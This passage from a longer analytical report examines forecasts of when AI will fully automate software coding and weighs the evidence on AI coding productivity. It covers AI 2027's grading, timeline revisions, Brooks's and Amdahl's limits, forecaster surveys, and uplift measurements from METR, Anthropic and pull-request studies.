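The group can also check its dates using a detailed schedule it once published. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. In their scenario, coding is fully automated in 2027 and superintelligence follows later that year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match humans generally, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

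*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with this schedule. A score of 100% means a quantity moved as fast as the scenario predicted. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. A preliminary update in July raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. If progress continued at 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%.

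The average includes a poor result for uplift, the measure that matters most here. According to the February figures, uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date, while benchmark scores, data centers and revenue came much closer to their predictions. The shortfall is partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, so growth since then may look better than the 17% figure. Still, the average is a weak guide to when coding will be automated, because it is made up largely of measures other than uplift.

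The scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. In the next chapter, China merges its AI projects and gives priority to computing power, but the group sees no sign that this has happened.

### How the dates have moved

The group's medians have moved in both directions since 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, in large part because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Since then the dates have come closer:

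| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | no forecast | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | no forecast | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the move in April. New models had longer time horizons than expected, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become far more popular. Claude Code's annualized revenue exceeded $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The move in August was smaller and came with the new emphasis on uplift.

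These medians are very uncertain. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Halstead thought his model's output was too confident, so he lowered its probabilities to 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Lifland gave a 90% chance by October 2070. All three gave at least a 50% chance that coding at a leading AI company would be automated by early 2030, but they disagreed widely about how long it would take if it wasn't.

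### The November revision

In November 2026 the group changed its mind much more abruptly. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given that less than a 4% chance. The speedup also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August progress had seemed to be behind that scenario.

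A 1.7x speedup in overall progress is a far bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

All the authors now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Such an AI must also be able to write the code that research needs, so the forecast implies an Automated Coder by then too, at least two years sooner than Lifland's August median.

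Their methods for dating the researcher milestone disagree by more than a year:

- The full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7x, gives February 2027.
- A straight-line projection of AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- An exponential projection of self-reported uplift gives mid-2028.

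The method closest to the August model gives the latest date. The authors suspect that an exponential forecast is too conservative, partly because it leaves out AI's contribution to AI research, but they add that the self-reports may be too optimistic.

The revision also shows how fragile these forecasts are. The forecast date moved by years within three months, mainly because of a single report with a wide range of uncertainty. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

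In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says he thinks the group moved in the right direction but went too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects mainly to a later step, from AI that automates AI research to AI that beats experts at almost everything. Progress there may depend on data from fields outside AI, and METR's report contains no evidence about that. This objection doesn't affect the forecast for coding, but his other argument does. He thinks more computing power for experiments probably drove some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI contributed less than METR guessed, and the 1.7x figure is too high.

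### One company, at full speed

All of these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The forecasters settled on this condition only in August. Before then, they had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for such delays, and some had privately assumed that they did not, so the earlier and later medians are not strictly comparable. Regulation or voluntary pauses would make the dates later. The group now argues for a pause, so its forecast is partly a warning about what will happen without one.

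The milestone also concerns coding at a single leading AI company, which gets the newest models first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company announced it. Ordinary firms get such models later and have older systems, different rules and less experience with agents.

Even at the AI company, a 20x coding uplift would speed up the whole job by much less than 20x. METR calculated in July 2026 that producing eight times as much code makes a researcher only about 2.8 times as productive if coding takes half of their working time and nothing else speeds up. On the same assumptions, a 20x coding uplift would make the researcher about 4.5 times as productive, which is slightly less than one of Yegge's jumps.

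## The forecast of one large change followed by slower gains

A third forecast is based on the gap between writing code faster and finishing the whole job faster. People who hold it accept that code now takes far less effort to write because of AI, but they argue that most of the remaining work is of a different kind, so better coding tools will add less and less.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

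In "No Silver Bullet", Brooks divided the difficulties of building software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties lie in deciding what the software must do: what data it holds, what rules apply in every case and how its parts fit together. The accidental ones lie in expressing those decisions in code that a machine can run. (Brooks used "accidental" in Aristotle's sense, to mean incidental.) In a booking system, a mistyped command is an accidental problem, while deciding what happens to a ticket when the airline also cancels the replacement flight is an essential one.

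Brooks thought the essential part would always be hard. Programmers turn any repeated part into a single subroutine, so a bigger program has more *different* parts, and the number of ways they interact grows faster than the number of parts. Software also has to fit the arbitrary rules of many institutions, its users keep asking for changes, and no single diagram can show its whole structure.

He claimed that no single development, in technology or management, would by itself bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He did expect many innovations together to bring a tenfold gain, which over ten years would be about 26% a year. But he ruled out a doubling every two years, or 41% a year. Five jumps of 1.3x in five years would be below that rate, and five jumps of 2x would be far above it.

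The reasoning depends on how much of the work is accidental. Removing all of it would give a tenfold gain only if it made up at least nine tenths of the total, and Brooks doubted that it did. In a follow-up chapter from 1995, *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, he put the accidental share at "about half or less", which would limit any further gain from removing it to twofold. He called this estimate an opinion but noted that the share is a question of fact.

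He explained earlier jumps in the same way. A programming language can at most supply every concept the programmer already has in mind, and the first move away from machine code brought the biggest gain. Time-sharing brings no further gain once the computer responds in about a tenth of a second, because people no longer notice the delay.

Brooks did not expect AI to be different: "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." He said that systems that generate a program from a statement of the problem worked in special cases such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts know many methods for solving it. He found it hard even to imagine how they could extend to ordinary software. This part of the essay has aged worst, because coding agents now routinely generate ordinary software from a description of the problem.

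### Amdahl's law

The nine-tenths condition is an instance of Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up a program less than people hope, because some steps can't run in parallel. The same arithmetic applies to any job in which only one part gets faster.

Suppose the whole job takes 1 unit of time, and a tool makes a share p of it s times faster. That share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

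speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

If coding takes up 35% of a 100-hour project, making coding ten times faster cuts the project to 65 + 3.5 = 68.5 hours, a speedup of 1.46x. A second tenfold gain saves only about three more hours and brings the speedup to 1.53x. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 65 hours, for a speedup of 1.54x. Yegge's four jumps of 5x could not speed up the project by more than that if they affected only coding.

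| Coding's share of the work | Coding 10x faster | Coding 100x faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.09x | 1.10x | 1.10x |
| 35% | 1.46x | 1.53x | 1.54x |
| 61% | 2.22x | 2.52x | 2.56x |
| 90% | 5.26x | 9.17x | 10x |

The 9% and 61% are the extremes in a 2019 review of how developers spend their time. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite the review in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* as evidence that writing code was never the bottleneck. The same 2019 paper also collected data from about 6,000 developers at Microsoft. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that they spent 15% of a typical day writing or reading code, 14% debugging and 8% running unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. Coding alone would limit the gain to 1.18x. Agents also debug and run tests, so the combined 37% is the better figure for them, and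 it allows a gain of up to 1.59x. These limits could be well off, because the activities he lists add up to only 74% of the day.

### Why the share may not stay fixed

The forecast of full automation uses the same formula, with AI's share of the coding as p and an infinite s. Lifland and colleagues expect that share to keep rising, whereas the argument for slower gains holds only if it stops well short of 100%.

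Speeding up more kinds of work therefore matters much more than speeding up coding again. Once coding is ten times faster, the project in the example takes 68.5 hours. A tool that halved the other 65 hours of work would cut the total to 36 hours and nearly double productivity. Making that other work four times faster instead would make overall productivity about five times its original level.

The boundary of essential work has already moved once. Brooks counted program design as essential, but Narayanan and Kapoor count it among the work that AI has mostly taken over.

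Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. When code becomes quick to write, a team may build three versions of a feature instead of holding a week of meetings about one. Brooks believed that clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried some versions of it, and he recommended rapid prototyping as an attack on the essential difficulty. Agents make prototypes much faster to build, although the client still needs time to try them.

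Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how well more of one input, such as code, makes up for less of another, such as planning. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of zero, so extra code cannot replace any planning. METR's estimate that eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive, when coding is half the job, matches an elasticity of 1. Under Amdahl's law, the same researcher would be only 1.8 times as productive.

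With coding at 35% of the work and an elasticity of 1, the first tenfold gain in coding would raise productivity 2.2x, and the second would raise it 2.2x again, to 5x in total. Whether later jumps fade therefore depends heavily on the elasticity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of GitHub developers that found eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. That result is closer to Amdahl's law, under which an eightfold gain in coding would raise productivity 1.4x, than to an elasticity of 1, which would give 2.1x.

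### The decide-execute-deliver sandwich

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to today's agents. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying the software and planning, executing is design and implementation, and delivering includes testing, verification, integration and maintenance. A team moves back and forth between these layers during a project.

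They think AI has already compressed most of the middle layer, so making it instant and perfect would change little. This is the clearest version of the forecast that the big change comes only once, although they write about jobs and give no productivity figure. They also claim that better AI alone will not overcome the resistance of the outer layers. They give a separate reason for each outer layer and a third that applies to both.

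Deciding what software should do takes longer than junior engineers expect, and rushing it causes trouble later. It requires knowledge of users, markets, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more of these decisions over time. But they argue that once AI can make a decision, that decision no longer gives a company an edge, so people move on to harder ones. Software keeps getting more complex, and they see no end to this process.

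That is a good reason to expect people to stay busy, but it doesn't show that their productivity will stop rising. A team that hands over routine decisions and takes on harder ones produces more than before. O'Reilly points out that one frame of a recent Marvel film may take as long to render as the entire first Pixar film did. Studios used faster computers to make better pictures, an improvement that rendering time per frame doesn't measure.

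Missing information may be a more serious obstacle. In CACM's *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, the engineer Siddhartha Rai gives the example of a sorting program. A model can easily write the textbook version, but a useful one depends on which records to sort, by what key, where they are stored and what format the next program needs. Those facts may be scattered over many documents or known only to the system's architects. A more capable model couldn't deduce them, but it could search the documents and ask the architects. Rai expects people to remain responsible for supplying this context "at least in the short term".

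The argument about delivering software rests on accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI is still so unreliable that a company would endanger itself if it shipped critical code without fully testing and understanding it. They cite SWE-chat, a dataset of volunteers' sessions with coding agents, in which users kept only 44% of the agents' code in the changes they saved. Code from barely supervised agents introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone.

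But better models may overcome AI's unreliability. The stronger part of the argument is that society can keep people accountable through norms, laws and policy even if AI becomes reliable. Liability law already does this to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting.

The accountability barrier is independent of capability, but it is a political choice that could go either way. It also doesn't determine how many hours of human work each product needs, since one person can be responsible for much more work with better tools, as a crane operator moves far more than a person without a crane. Programmers have long been responsible for programs whose machine code they never read. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) defends reading the code in general, but accepts that people don't need to for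 proofs of concept or for software they write for themselves, a category he says is growing. Accountability will probably slow automation much more in banking software than in a tool that one person uses.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people must deeply understand the code, the business and its environment to decide well or to vouch for the result. Willison (2026) partly agrees. AI helps him decide and verify as well as write code, which weakens the idea that it speeds up only coding. But he says that even with unlimited AI help, the value he produces would depend on how well he understands the problems and the agents' solutions.

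This is the most convincing of their reasons, because one person can absorb only so much in a day. Willison has described being mentally exhausted by 11am from supervising agents. But agents can also speed up learning. In SWE-chat, 19% of users' requests were for help understanding existing code, compared with 13% for new code. The limit also applies only while a person has to understand the system. If agents become reliable enough, companies may decide that nobody needs to understand some of their software.

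### One more layer of abstraction

A new layer of abstraction lets programmers ignore details they used to handle. Compilers did this for machine instructions. O'Reilly adds the later examples of Windows, which spared most programmers from writing the code that controls a printer or a disk drive, and services such as Stripe, which let a website take payments with very little programming. He sees AI as the next layer, which lets people describe a program in ordinary language. Osmani (2026), in *The Factory Model*, also thinks the level of abstraction has changed again, making coding dramatically different but leaving software engineering the same at its core.

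If that is right, the main gain comes once, when programmers move up to the new layer, plain English. There may be no layer above it, because somebody still has to say what they want.

The history supports this forecast only in part. O'Reilly describes a long series of new layers. He calls the present one the most powerful yet and is willing to suppose that it will make programmers ten times as productive. His examples suggest that large changes recur, although they were spread over about seventy years. He mainly argues that programmers will still have work, which could be true at almost any rate of productivity growth.

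AI also differs from a compiler in one way that could limit its gains and another that could prolong them. Unlike a programming language, English doesn't give each statement an exact meaning. Brooker (2025) expects natural language to form the core of future programming languages, but says ambiguous wording has caused a common bug in implementations of Paxos, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. People who program in English will therefore have to check for misunderstandings that a compiler would never introduce. On the other hand, the FORTRAN compiler never became able to decide what a program should do, while newer AI models can take on larger and vaguer requests than older ones. The level at which people program may therefore keep rising after they switch to AI.

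### Forecasters with longer timelines

Some surveys of forecasters give much later dates for advanced AI than the AI Futures Project does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers given between 20 April and 11 May by a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

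These dates are not forecasts of automated coding, because the two milestones are very different:

| | Automated Coder | The panel's milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Coding | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of economically useful non-physical tasks |
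| Availability and cost | One company is enough | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

AI could therefore write all the code at a leading company in 2028 and still not reach the panel's milestone for decades, for example if it remained worse than good lawyers at some of their tasks.

The panel's forecasts for software are much earlier. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups expected a time horizon of about three and a half hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR's benchmark already showed a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. At the doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted in April, the time horizon would reach eight hours about six months later. Even so, completing a well-defined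 task that takes a person a day is far short of doing a software engineer's whole job.

The panel's record so far suggests that it underestimates how fast AI capabilities will improve. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. One early success wouldn't refute a 60% forecast, but it would be consistent with the panel underestimating progress. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming benchmark, by the end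 of 2026. His forecast was well above the average from experts and superforecasters, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

The forecasters underestimated the models but did better on the economy. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he agrees that there have been none. This pattern would appear if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the outer layers, but also if companies had not yet had time to put the new models to use.

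## How large the gain is today and how fast it is growing

The forecasts start from very different estimates of how much AI helps programmers now, from Kokotajlo's 2x for coding to the 625x that Yegge gets by multiplication. Researchers have timed programmers with and without AI, asked them how much it helps, and counted the changes they make to their programs. The results range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain, but they come from different people, dates and definitions of output.

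### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks of about two hours and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They had defined the tasks in advance, so they could not seem more productive by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

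The programmers finished 246 tasks. The tasks done with AI took 19% longer than those done without it (uncertainty interval 2% to 39%), which is a speed uplift of 0.84x. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

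Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Their projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. More than half had never used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR gave them, but AI slowed the experienced Cursor users about as much as the others.

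The 19% figure is now out of date, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The error in the programmers' own estimates matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of such estimates.

### Why the follow-up trial is unreliable

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates are equivalent to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, but both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

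METR considers these figures a poor guide to the real effect and thinks they are probably too low. By this time, many programmers disliked working without AI, and that distorted the trial in several ways:

- Some refused to take part, because the coin toss would take AI away from them for half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.
- Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand.
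- Some did not finish the tasks they had to do by hand. One finished none of them.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the gain. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 4% less time with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, an uplift of almost 2x. If the programmer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured uplift is 1.04x.

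Programmers who used agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. METR considered this problem milder than the missing tasks, but it will get worse as people run more agents at once.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for larger gains within the same data. The speedup was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. So the programmers had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the average. But 12% is a small gain for tasks where they had expected to save a lot of time.

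### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid the problem that spoiled the second trial, because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. METR's medians of 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value come from a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Only a quarter were software engineers, and the largest group was academics and PhD students.

On one of the value questions, the median respondent put value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. That is a rise of 54% in the first year and an expected rise of 25% in the second. The gain (uplift minus 1) doubled about every seven months in the first year, but would take about 20 months to double at the rate expected for the second.

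The expected slowdown is only weak evidence for the forecast of one large change followed by smaller gains. Respondents reported an increase of 0.7 over the past year and expected 0.5 over the next, which is roughly what people would answer if they extrapolated in a straight line.

The starting figure may also be too high. In early 2025, the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up by about 1.3x when it was slowing them down. If the survey respondents misremember that period in the same way, the true gain started below 1.3x and might have grown faster than the series suggests, unless people still exaggerate as much today.

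METR found other reasons for caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. Seven respondents claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the mistaken estimates in the first trial.

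### Anthropic's internal figures

The largest gains in any company's data come from Anthropic. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company calls this count conservative because it cannot trace all of Claude's code and because other automatic tools wrote some of the rest. Claude's true share probably is higher, because if engineers merge eight times as much code as before and Claude accounts for 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times their entire former output, which is probably more than they write by hand.

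The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. A programmer who dictates every line to an agent and works no faster than before has 100% AI-written code but an uplift of 1x. AI writes 75% of Google's new code, according to figures from its chief executive in the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), but Google's uplift can't be worked out from that share.

The amount of code per person is more informative. Thomas Kwa of METR reports that it was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so it more than tripled in six months. Most of that growth came between the first two of these quarters, when staff got access to Mythos Preview. It rose another 38% in the second quarter of 2026, which is still fast for a single quarter.

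Anthropic itself thinks the 8x overstates the gain, and Kwa gives three plausible reasons:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, code for tasks with AI was somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long. A middle value of 1.83 would cut the 8x to about 4.4x.
- Engineers may produce code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.
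- Engineers may spend more time on code than is good for their research, for instance because writing it with AI is fun.

The wordiness of AI-written code affects the size of the gain more than its growth. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, and people who have used both Mythos and its predecessor do not find Mythos much wordier. Most of the rise from 2.5x to 8x is therefore probably code that adds functionality, though it is less clear how much that functionality is worth.

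In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of its research staff, the median estimate was a 4x gain over working without AI. Anthropic asked only about the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on even without AI, which should exclude tools that nobody needed. It still suspects that the estimates are somewhat exaggerated, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what the figure would mean if taken literally, which is that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour. That is a very strong claim, and probably few people had it in mind when they answered a quick poll.

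An earlier Anthropic survey, published in December 2025, gives a much lower starting point. Staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive, with both figures two to three times as high as a year before. For its forecast, the AI Futures Project extrapolates from polls that start at 1.25x, for a model released in September 2025. Starting at 1.5x would remove one of the three and a half doublings of the gain in those polls.

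There is less public information about later models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, the new model speeds up the company's AI research in line with existing trends but remains well below its human researchers and engineers.

### Work on OpenAI's coding agent

Outsiders can examine some of OpenAI's work because the code of its agent Codex is public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI, then added up the estimates for each contributor's working day.

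In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of the days contained more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work. The share fell to about 1% in the second half of the year, then jumped to 5% in early 2026 and reached 8% in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's code output also began rising sharply around early 2026.

These estimates are an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. The highest of the three models' estimates was also typically 2.5 times the lowest. Even so, 75% of the days in the latest quarter contained less than 12 hours' worth of work, or 1.5 times an eight-hour day. The contributors may have done other work that never reached this repository, but these figures make it unlikely that they were routinely ten times as productive as before.

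### Pull requests at two companies

Several recent studies count *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A change becomes part of the program when somebody merges it. Pull requests are closer to finished work than lines of code are, although they vary greatly in size and value.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, from January to April 2026. Early adopters merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they would have without an agent (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), based on a comparison with colleagues who never adopted either one. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

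Microsoft's engineers had already had AI for code completion and chat for years, so the 24% measures the step from those tools to agents. Yegge expected such a step to multiply productivity by five. Engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks without one, but they may have had easier work in the weeks when they used it. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools, yet their result is far below Yegge's forecast.

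A more ambitious rollout produced a larger rise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

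AI probably caused only part of that. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was 1.46x. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest grew as they used it more. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. In the view of He and colleagues, those methods understate a gain that grows over time, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as if it would have happened anyway.

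The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target for pull requests tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. Some of that growth may be because AI writes wordier code. Longer working hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest gained nothing. But developers did not choose at random how much to use AI, and the most productive ones may simply have used it more.

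Gains also grew more slowly than use. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 a month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The gain would probably be smaller at a company with fewer tools or less enthusiasm, and the researchers treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

### When programmers lost access to a better model

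If productivity grows with each new model, output should rise soon after programmers switch to a better one. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) could test this because a US export control directive cut off Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software.

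Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. With Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The Fable 5 users did not open fewer pull requests during the suspension, though Hua had no reliable comparison group for that count.

The study also found that in the week after an ordinary model upgrade in 2026, programmers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. Hua suspects that programmers mostly give agents work that the older model can already do. Programmers do not seem to have moved on to harder tasks after an upgrade, since their pull request descriptions did not get longer and the share of new features did not grow.

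The merge rate is an insensitive measure, however, because programmers merged about 95% of their pull requests even before the upgrades. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, the programmers who opened them did 95% of the merging, so a merge shows only that they considered the work finished. A better model could save them time or improve the code without changing the merge rate.

The number of pull requests has more room to grow, and its interval allows for a sizable effect. Anthropic's Opus models had five upgrades in the ten months to September 2026. Together they would raise output by 13% at 2.4% each, or by 63% at 10.2% each, the top of the interval. Programmers may also need more than a week to learn what a new model can do. The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden jump with each release, but not against steady growth.

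### Why the figures disagree

People probably exaggerate how much AI speeds them up or adds to the value of their work, but nobody knows by how much. METR knows of only one study that compared reported and measured gains for the same people and tasks, its own first trial. The programmers in it estimated an uplift of 1.25x, about 1.5 times the measured 0.84x. If people exaggerated by the same factor in 2026, the survey's 3x for speed would fall to 2x, its highest median for value to 1.3x, and Anthropic's 4x to 2.7x. The factor may well have changed, but this correction is large enough to close much of the gap between surveys and measurements.

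Extra low-value tasks, like the dashboard that nobody much needed, widen the gap further by inflating speed estimates. Anthropic worded its poll to avoid this, but METR suspects that respondents to such polls still think of the tasks they do now instead of the ones they would have done without AI.

The workers and their code also differ. At the company with the doubling target, AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. The programmers in METR's first trial worked on projects averaging ten years old. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, have early access to the best models and long practice in using them.

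The dates of the measurements matter for the same reason. The first trial used models from before agents worked well, while Anthropic's poll was about a model the public could not yet use. Most of the other measurements end in spring 2026, so they don't cover the stronger models released since.

Together, the studies suggest that by spring 2026 agents had raised the output of programmers who adopted them to perhaps 1.2x to 1.5x what it was with older tools. Compared with no AI, the gain in value was probably below 2x for most technical workers and higher at Anthropic. Kokotajlo's figure of 2x for coding alone is compatible with this, because AI speeds up coding more than any other part of the job.

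### How fast the gain is growing

The growth rates differ even more than the levels. The table converts each change into a factor per year:

| Measure | Change | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trials, speed of the returning programmers | 0.84x to 1.22x | Early to late 2025 | More than 1.45x |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.3x to 2x | March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.5x |
| METR's survey, expected value | 2x to 2.5x | March 2026 to March 2027 | 1.25x |
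| He and colleagues, pull requests per developer | 1x to 2.09x, or 1.46x from AI | Early 2025 to April 2026 | 1.4x to 1.9x |
| Hua, merged pull requests | 2.4% per upgrade | Five upgrades in ten months | 1.15x |
| Anthropic's 2025 survey, own productivity | About 1.2x to 1.5x | One year | 1.2x to 1.3x |
| Anthropic's staff polls | 1.25x to 4x | Seven months | 7x |
| Anthropic, code per person | 2.5x to 8x | Six months | 10x |

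The first row is the least reliable because its starting figure covers all 16 original programmers, not only the 10 who returned, and the two trials' intervals overlap. The last two rows cover short periods that include the arrival of Mythos Preview, so they may show a single jump instead of a lasting rate. Without those two rows, every estimate lies between about 1.15x and 1.9x a year.

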